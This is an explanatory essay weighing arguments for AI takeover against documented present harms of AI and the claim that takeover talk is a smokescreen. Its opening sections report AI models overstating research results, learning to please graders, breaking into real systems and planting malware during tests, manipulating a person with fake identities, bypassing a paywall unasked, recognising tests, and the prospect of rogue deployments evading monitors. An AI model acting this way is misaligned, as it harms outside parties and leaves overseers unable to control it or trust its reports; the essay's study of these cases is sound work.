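An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do all of AI research, including the parts that are hard to score. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a direct test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, with a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. Both fell far short, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability to invent.

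*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested agents on something closer to ordinary academic research. Kirgis and colleagues gave them two research questions whose answers were unpublished, so the agents could not look them up. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they illustrate the difference between running an experiment and knowing whether it means anything.

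METR has seen the same weakness. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

| Research work | How AI did |
|---|---|
| Checking on training runs at OpenAI (Udinmwen) | 79% success |
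| Two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI (Udinmwen) | 46% success |
| Complex coding for running models at OpenAI (Udinmwen) | 25% success |
| Inventing a training method (Epoch AI) | 15% of the human method's gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% for Claude Fable 5 |
| Designing a useful AI test (METR) | None useful |

Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this pattern. It works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in mathematics and most programming. Nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research question is good. If AI stays weak at judging research questions, that judgement will remain a bottleneck.

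The weakness may not last. METR now rates the best models' test designs as borderline acceptable, but a year ago they were clearly below standard. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The premise that AI can do AI research without human help is therefore false today, but the companies are planning for it to become true quite soon.

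### What training rewards

Developers who use reinforcement learning can repeat King Midas's mistake. They want a model to help its users, but they reward it for getting a high score from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. The most helpful answer usually gets the highest score. When it doesn't, a model that has learned to produce what the grader rewards will do better in training than one that has learned to be helpful.

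Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers preferred another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader would reward, which suggests that the training was teaching the model to pursue a high score.

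This is some of the clearest evidence that training can produce an aim that no developer intended. But it comes from only one training run, which didn't include the safety training that companies add before they release a model. A preference for pleasing a grader is also very different from a wish to rule the world. It would become dangerous if a model became capable enough to get high scores by deceiving or controlling whoever awards them.

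*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, addresses whether reward-seeking will grow by giving a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training. They predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere. If a model trains equally on a thousand kinds of task, a trick that suits only one kind gets a thousandth of the practice, while working out what the grader rewards gets practice in all of them. If they are right, the broad training that makes models useful also encourages reward-seeking. This is still a prediction, and developers could weaken the effect with better graders.

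### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model put harmful software in a public repository, where programmers could have downloaded it. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

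In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. A sceptic could fairly say that the models were following instructions in what the testers had said was a safe place, but they ought to have stopped when they found evidence that it was real.

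The incidents support one part of the takeover argument, that a capable system may cross important boundaries to reach an ordinary goal. They show no plan to seize power. The testers set the tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real person to approve malicious code, Bot Mutiny reports. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Here too the model was pursuing its task, but it did so by manipulating a stranger, which is one of the skills a takeover would require.

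This behaviour also occurs outside tests. According to the same outlet, Anthropic has confirmed that Claude got round a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia during an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked it to. It obtained only totals, not voters' records, so the harm was slight. The case matters because nobody had told the model that it was in a simulation.

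Tests may also make models look safer than they are. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Notes*, had AI investigators explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because something in an alignment test looked fake. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The break-ins also suggest the opposite danger, that a model used to artificial settings may treat the real world as another exercise.

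### Does a language model have goals?

The writer Richard Seymour objects that a language model has no goals of its own. On this view, it produces likely text, and any goal it seems to have comes from the user's instructions, its training text or the company that trained it. If this is right, saying that a model "wants" something misunderstands what kind of thing it is.

The usual reply is that only behaviour matters for risk. A chess program has no wish to win, but it will still take your queen, and you can predict its moves better by assuming it is trying to win than by studying its code. Similarly, the firms whose systems the models entered had a break-in to deal with, whatever was going on inside the models. This reply refutes the view that a machine without desires must be harmless.

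This does not fully answer the objection, because a takeover would require a system, or many copies of it, to pursue the same end for months and in many different situations. A model that takes a new aim from every set of instructions may do serious damage during one task, but it would not carry that aim into the next. The useful part of Seymour's objection is therefore the question of how stable a model's aims are, which experiments can help answer.

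The o3 experiment is the best evidence against Seymour on this point. No user told the model to prefer its grader, and the preference grew stronger as training went on. The preference came from the company's training, as he would expect, but that makes it no less likely to persist, just as people still act on appetites that came from evolution. Nobody has yet shown that a released model pursues a hidden aim of its own across months of unrelated work, so for today's systems Seymour is closer to right about lasting projects than about goals in general.

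### Could today's systems take control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, judged in February that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control. It also judged that they are improving in relevant abilities, such as working without supervision, and warned that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use.

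Later findings cast some doubt on the first half of that judgement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. Starting one would be far easier than keeping it going once engineers began to look for it. But METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

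In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Nothing METR or Anthropic has reported suggests that today's models could run without the people who supply their electricity and chips.

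## What harm is AI doing now?

Warnings of an AI takeover rest largely on predictions about future systems, while critics of present AI can point to court files, official inquiries and lists of the dead. The harm they describe comes from three sources. An AI system may work badly, as when a face-matching program picks out the wrong person. It may work as its owner intends, as when the program correctly identifies a protester for a government that jails protesters. Or people may trust it too much, as when an officer doesn't check for an alibi before arresting the person the program identified.

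These harms call for different remedies. More accurate software would prevent some wrongful arrests, but it would also help a government that jails protesters. Officers might also check its results less often if it were usually right.

### Decisions about benefits and jobs

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of fraud or error, and its staff examined the riskiest. Applicants could score higher if they did not have Dutch nationality. In 2020 the national data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff were not told why an application had scored high. Over the years, officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and some had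 to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

It is less clear how much of this was the model's fault. People decided how to treat the families it helped to flag as suspicious. A parliamentary inquiry criticised two practices that did not require AI: rules that could make parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, and investigators' decisions to stop payments to entire groups of families at once.

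Decisions by private companies are harder to examine. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday and that every employer turned him down. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. That figure suggests how many people a biased tool could affect, but it isn't evidence of bias. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Applicants who are rejected automatically rarely learn how the software ranked them, so few are in a position to sue.

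### Surveillance

The gravest documented case comes from Xinjiang, in western China, where police used a system that combined checkpoint records, camera footage and phone data to flag people for investigation. In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a set of leaked documents called the *China Cables*. According to a government bulletin in the set, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. China calls the documents fabricated. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that detentions in the region may amount to crimes against humanity.

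How much of the system counts as AI is debatable. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app in 2019 and found that many of the flags seemed to follow simple rules, such as flagging households that used too much electricity. The system did harm without sophisticated technology, and making it more accurate would not have removed that harm.

London's Metropolitan Police use facial recognition under far stronger legal limits. They reported that scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Eight of the false alerts involved Black people, which is troubling, although ten cases are too few to establish a bias. Defenders of the cameras point to the arrests. Opponents object that the police scanned millions of people they didn't suspect of anything, which a lower error rate wouldn't change.

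### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the total at 168. Keaten's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that investigators working for the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not published its own findings, and President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible.

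The error was years old. The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. So the staff who prepared the targets didn't know the building was a school. A former Pentagon employee told Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the office updating the list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, and that work on the list had stopped.

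The two countries used AI through the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, suggests targets, and lets staff plan a strike in minutes rather than hours or days. It also uses language models such as Claude to summarise documents. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

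People who have looked into the strike disagree about Maven's role in it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who said the compound was probably on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. They said AI might have prevented the strike, because software comparing old and new satellite images could have spotted the school's new walls and separate entrance. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation for the opposite view, that military staff fed intelligence into Maven and assumed it would catch any mistakes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the strike under "lack of capability or robustness", a label assigned by a program.

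Haste and misplaced trust fit the evidence better than a technical failure does. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the platform for preparing targets contained alerts.

That doesn't clear AI altogether. A military that strikes 1,000 targets in a day has little time to check each one, and it could hardly work at that pace without software like Maven. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that such short reviews make mistakes inevitable. But reviewers had missed this mistake for seven years, so a slower campaign might have hit the school too. The Pentagon's findings could help settle this. Meanwhile, US Central Command has tightened its procedures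 and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This may well catch outdated entries, as long as reviewers don't skip their own checks because of it.

AI's role is clearer in two less famous incidents. In spring 2026, an American analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons parts. Jacobin, citing CNN, reports that military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials discovered the error.

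The other incident took place in Syria in 2019, during the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that an early version of Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander ordered an attack on it. Two farm workers died and a third lost an arm, though the US military rejects the survivor's account that they were civilians. The software worked as intended in detecting the vehicle, but it couldn't identify the people inside. Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in late 2017. The number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, so the rise may have had other causes.

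### Chatbots and mental health

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

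The two sides disagree about the source of the harm. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in very long conversations, which would be a case of AI working badly. The parents argue that the company designed ChatGPT to keep people talking and make them emotionally dependent, in which case it worked as intended. An update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 gives their argument some support. The update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI explained that it had relied too much on users' thumbs-up ratings in training. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and such answers can be dangerous for someone in a crisis.

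In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. But these figures don't show how many people the chatbot made worse. Suicidal thoughts are common, and many people who have them would turn to whatever is available to talk to.

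Chatbots can also help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did. Clinicians had spent years developing it, and the researchers monitored its messages, so the result is weak evidence about general chatbots that teenagers use alone. Nobody has yet reliably estimated whether general chatbots do more harm than good to people in distress.

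### Pay and jobs

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. In 2023 Uber introduced an algorithm that sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Afterwards the drivers' average hourly income, before costs such as fuel, fell from more than £22 to just over £19 after inflation, and Uber's typical share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Uber disputes the figures and says all its drivers earn at least the minimum wage. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. If the findings hold more widely, drivers lost income because of software that was working as Uber intended.

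The evidence on job losses from AI is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records for millions of American workers and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records up to 2024 and found that AI had practically no effect on earnings or hours.

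Both could be right, since a fall in hiring among the young may barely move an average across all ages. There are several reasons why nobody can say how many jobs AI has cost:

- **Other causes.** Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both reduced hiring in the same occupations and the same years as AI did.
- **Missing hires.** A company that dismisses a worker leaves a record, but one that never advertises a post does not.
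- **Stated reasons.** An executive may credit AI with job cuts to impress investors, or avoid mentioning it for fear of bad publicity.
- **Delay.** Both studies mostly measured the effects of chatbots, and today's agents can do far longer tasks.

The Danish result is therefore good evidence that early chatbots did not cause mass unemployment, but weak evidence of what AI is doing to jobs in late 2026.

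### Data centres

AI's environmental harms are unusual because they don't depend on the system's output. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a large data centre in south Memphis in 2024, close to mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industrial pollution. It installed gas turbines to get power quickly, as many as 35 according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, and ran them without air permits. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and can aggravate asthma. The company said temporary turbines didn't need a permit, and the county health department approved 15 permanent ones in July 2025. Tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but left out ozone, the main harmful ingredient of smog. Nobody has shown how many illnesses, if any, the turbines caused.

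The AI industry's harms can overlap. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government defended a Musk data centre in a federal lawsuit by saying that the military had used the centre's AI for strikes on Iran.

Nationally, electricity is a bigger problem than water. In a report for the US Department of Energy, Shehabi and colleagues (2024) estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Households that never use AI pay some of the cost. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26. That is about $140 per resident, although businesses pay part of it. Slow approval of new power plants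 also pushed up prices.

The report to the Energy Department estimated that data centres directly used 66 billion litres of water in 2023, roughly what 600,000 Americans use at home. This is very little for a country of 340 million people but could be a serious burden on a dry town with several data centres. All these figures cover data centres of every kind, including those that store email and stream films. Companies publish too little for outsiders to estimate AI's share with any precision.

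### Why critics call these harms neglected

Critics argue that the people who profit from AI would rather discuss its future than the harm it does now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for executives who don't want to deal with the harm their products already do. She finds it suspicious that they called for a slowdown in September, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Jacobin accepts that a future superintelligence deserves investigation but argues that the debate has made people forget the damage that flawed AI does now.

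Many of the people harmed also have little power to make others pay attention. Dutch parents on benefits, detainees in Xinjiang and rejected job applicants had no access to the records that would have proved their case, because the government or company responsible controlled those records. They were harmed one at a time, which made a pattern hard to see.

Journalists investigated Minab for months, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the war, so the harm was not neglected in the sense of going unreported. But the victims lack redress. When an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month. Nine months after Minab, it still has not accepted responsibility, and there are more obvious explanations for its silence than a public preoccupation with superintelligence.

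## What does it mean to call takeover talk a smokescreen?

Critics who call talk of an AI takeover a smokescreen argue that it serves commercial and political interests and hides the harm AI already does. The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia made an early version of this argument in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), where he likened technology companies that warn of the singularity to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires. According to Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, he suggested that the companies' motives include a weakness for the grandiose, free publicity and political gain.

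The argument contains four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Warnings of extinction advertise the power of the product. | Investors or customers pay more because a company has warned them. | They ignore the warnings or take fright. |
| **Capture** | Companies use warnings to win rules that favour the leading firms. | Companies that warn lobby for rules that burden smaller rivals most, and get them. | They fight binding rules, or the rules exempt smaller rivals. |
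| **Diversion** | Warnings draw attention, money or law away from present harms. | Concern, funding or legislation about present harms falls because talk of takeover has grown. | Work on present harms grows as fast as it would have anyway. |
| **Responsibility** | Talk of machines that act on their own hides the people and firms who build and use them. | Courts, officials or the public blame companies less when they think of AI as an agent. | They blame companies just as much, or more. |

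Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, a company's warnings might attract investors and also make legislators stricter about wrongful arrests.

### Critics outside the industry and inside it

The smokescreen argument appeared almost as soon as the fear of superintelligence reached the public. In November 2014 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, compared belief in superhuman machines to a religion that tells people to build pyramids for a god when the pyramids really serve the priests. He added that most people who had done well in the new economy, himself included, were not villains.

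An editorial in Nature (2023) brought the argument into the scientific mainstream, a month after company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine pushes countries to compete for it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The editorial said this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's effects on society, told Nature that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

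Other critics focus on where the belief came from. In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, to seven overlapping ideologies. They call the set TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) explain in a review of research on existential risk from AI. Transhumanists want to improve the human body and mind through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

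This account implies that many executives believe what they say, which fits badly with the picture of them as cynics. It also explains why hopes of paradise and fears of extinction so often come from the same people. Like Thelot's comparison with religious prophecy, it can't show that the fears are wrong. The label also covers some people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and some who want to ban it.

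By 2025 critics were mainly targeting the idea of AGI itself. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, called it "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the title of a paper that year. In December James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argued that company heads had cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires enormous investment and little regulation. The journalists who attacked the executives' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 were adding to an established argument.

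Another version of the smokescreen charge favours the industry, or at least part of it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main AI research team, had said in 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Sacks and Ng rarely mention present harms, such as those to Dutch parents or Uber drivers. They object that spreading fear will lead to too much regulation, whereas Nature's editorial warned of too little.

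### Purposes, effects and useful by-products

Suppose the head of an AI company warns of extinction and investors respond by buying the company's shares. The executive acted in bad faith if the warning was meant to raise the share price, but not if the executive simply believed it and the rise was an unintended benefit to the company.

People can benefit from doing something without that being why they do it, though it's easy to infer the motive from the benefit. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, criticised that inference in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982). Employers may gain when their workers quarrel with each other, but it doesn't follow that the employers started the quarrels, or that their gain explains why the quarrels continue.

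Elster accepted that an unintended benefit can sometimes explain a behaviour, but only under strict conditions. The behaviour must produce the benefit, and the benefit must sustain the behaviour through its effect on the group that gains. He found that social scientists usually showed that the benefit existed but assumed that it sustained the behaviour.

O'Sullivan's essay has this weakness. He writes that the shift of attention to superintelligence is "neither accidental nor benign" and does "very intentional political work". Most of his evidence, however, is that executives gain from the shift, which would be just as true if their gain were only a by-product. He does describe one real feedback loop, but the people in it believe in the risk and are deliberately trying to prevent a catastrophe. Philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most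 good, pay for research on AI risk. The movement also encourages its members to take jobs in government and at AI companies, where they spread the concern.

The pursuit of profit could also encourage takeover talk without anyone lying. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) argues that hype is a structural part of an industry that depends on venture capital. Venture investors make most of their money from a few companies that become enormous, so they look for founders who make enormous claims. Founders who sincerely believe they are building the most powerful technology in history would tend to get the money, hire people who agree with them and appear in the news. Confirming this explanation would require evidence that investors prefer founders who talk this way to equally able founders who don't.

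Lennard avoids the problem by setting aside what the executives believe and claiming only that their warnings are convenient. This claim is easier to defend but explains less, because if the convenience is a by-product, the executives might have given the same warnings without it. Her suspicion about the timing of their call for a slowdown goes further, because it makes sense only if they chose the moment.

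A claim about hidden motives can also become impossible to test. Leroux and Larivée criticise believers in the singularity for ignoring the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk being proved wrong. But they also suggest that technology companies protect their image whether they speak for AI or against it. If an executive's optimism and alarm both count as evidence of self-interest, nothing an executive says could count against that claim. Leroux and Larivée give a better example of how to treat a speaker with a stake in the answer. The head of the chip company Nvidia declared Moore's law dead, and days later the head of its rival Intel declared it alive. Each answer suited the speaker's own product, but counting transistors can show which one is right.

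### Selling a product by warning about it

According to the sales claim, warning that AI could end humanity helps sell it, because a technology that powerful must also be able to do almost anything else. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads an industry's exaggerated claims. Richard Seymour applies the term to warnings from Anthropic's staff in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

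Seymour accepts that they mean it. He thinks they use the danger to justify their work, arguing that if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will. OpenAI's founders partly justified the company this way in 2015, soon after Google bought the rival lab DeepMind. This kind of sales pitch can work when the speaker is sincere, and may even work better.

The AI Now Institute makes the case in more detail, arguing that the promise of AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments" because it can justify any present harm by a future benefit. For example, Eric Schmidt has defended data centres' energy use on the grounds that people won't organise themselves to solve climate change and that AI has the best chance of solving it. The institute argues that warnings of extinction have the same effect as promises. They make flawed systems look all-powerful and draw attention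 to the technology they are meant to restrain.

Most of this evidence concerns the promise of AGI, and it is good evidence. Companies do put AGI at the centre of their appeals to investors, and one agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. But the sales claim is about warnings, and investors may buy shares because they expect huge profits while regarding talk of extinction as an embarrassment. To test the claim, researchers would have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the promises that usually accompany them.

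Part of the institute's case is also out of date. It described AI models in 2025 as shallow and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The best models can now do far longer tasks than they could then. But the smokescreen claim doesn't depend on the models being weak, because a company can also use takeover talk to advertise a strong product.

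Vinsel's idea of criti-hype also applies to some critics who warn about AI's present harms. He was writing mainly about academics and journalists who turn a company's boasts into accusations. A critic who says that social media companies can control people's minds, for example, is repeating in a disapproving tone what those companies tell advertisers. Bareis and colleagues object to exaggeration about superintelligence, but they single out for its fresh perspective a paper that engages in criti-hype about a present harm. It asserts that corporations have already built a machine "infinitely better" than any human at manipulating people.

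Some critics on the left want to stop dismissing warnings as advertising. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer call this response "dangerously inadequate" when people are already losing jobs and visas because of AI. They have a point, because a critic who has spent years insisting that AI doesn't work will struggle to explain why it needs strict regulation.

### Which rules, and for whom?

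A law that required every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on safety tests would barely affect a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but it could put a start-up out of business. If fear of extinction helped to pass such a law, the large company would benefit from having less competition.

The capture claim can be true even if the people who raise the alarm are sincere. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen explained it with a theory the economist Bruce Yandle had proposed forty years earlier. Baptists in the American South campaigned against Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, made more money when the shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, sincere safety campaigners are the Baptists, and executives who want protection from competitors are the bootleggers. But an executive can fear a catastrophe and still prefer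 the safety law that costs rivals most.

Andreessen and Ng invest in AI start-ups, and Sacks was a venture capitalist before he went to the White House, so they have interests of their own in how this argument turns out.

The two camps of critics disagree about the effect of the alarm. Nature's editorial said that it weakens the case for regulation, while Sacks said that it was producing far too much regulation. They could both be partly right if the alarm leads to strict rules for imagined future systems and few for existing products. Checking this would require looking at the details of particular laws, such as which companies they cover and who lobbied for the exemptions, because neither the number of new laws nor a company's public statement that it welcomes regulation would settle it.

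Swoboda and colleagues point out that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy usually played down the dangers of their products, which gives some reason to doubt the smokescreen claim. A company that exaggerates the dangers may frighten legislators into passing rules it can't control. Using alarm to capture regulation is therefore risky, although a company confident of its influence might still try it.

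### Taking the diversion claim apart

The diversion claim is the most popular of the four, and critics usually state it in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and their co-authors turned it into an explicit argument so that they could test it. In their version, which they call the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
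- It allows companies to focus public discussion on future risks.
- It leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract people.

They find the argument weakest in its claims about causes. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, just as warnings of extinction became common. But ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and its success probably explains both the investment and the warnings. Executives also influenced policy long before anybody feared superintelligence, because they are rich and run important companies.

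They doubt that the other two effects exist. Google took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, so companies still act when a present fault embarrasses them. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention to one topic doesn't always reduce attention to another. A person who starts to worry about superintelligence may become more interested in AI's other dangers. But they concede that some trade-offs exist. A laboratory worried about bias might spend its time removing offensive material from training data, while one worried about takeover might consider that work useless.

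This is a good criticism of a careless argument, but it doesn't refute the diversion claim. A few examples from California can't show how many laws on present harms legislators would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Bareis and colleagues reply in effect that public and political attention is limited, so focusing on one future takes attention away from something else. Which side is right depends on the timescale. In a two-hour hearing, time spent on one topic is lost to the other, but a legislature has time for both over a decade. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

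The diversion claim also depends on an answer to the question of whether takeover is a real danger, though its supporters don't always notice this. The *Nature* editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" are not constructive, while serious discussion of "actual risks" is. This wording presupposes that existential risks are not actual ones. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), a reply written within a month, quotes the editorial's conclusion.

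Only O'Sullivan's version of the diversion claim requires bad faith. If takeover talk does divert attention from present harms, it could be simply because extinction attracts more press coverage than a faulty benefits system.

### Who is responsible when a machine acts?

Critics argue that stories of machines seizing power make people more likely to overlook human responsibility for what AI systems do. If people say that "the AI decided" to refuse a loan, they may forget to ask who bought the system, who chose its settings and who could have overruled it.

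Lanier defended the claim by imagining a small, cheap drone that can kill people and that anyone can print at home. Teenagers or terrorists might release swarms of them, or an AI system might take over the printers and do the same. Lanier argued that the difference hardly matters, because the danger comes from the drones and society has to stop them from spreading in either case. In his view, worrying about the software is a way of avoiding that hard political problem.

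Lanier was right that controls on the drones would help whether people or an AI system were behind them. But what happens next depends heavily on which it is. Police can arrest teenagers, and terrorists run out of money and recruits. A system that could copy itself and plan well might look for another weapon once the drones were gone. Lanier could ignore this in 2014 because no such system existed, so his example shows only that AI wasn't the main problem yet.

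In an interview with Visionary Marketing (2024), Ganascia advised people to be wary of those behind AI rather than of AI itself. Leroux and Larivée suspect that executives warn us about their creations to gain our trust. They go too far when they add that AI is dangerous only when people use it maliciously. Military planes took off after the American analyst's chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons parts, even though the analyst meant no harm.

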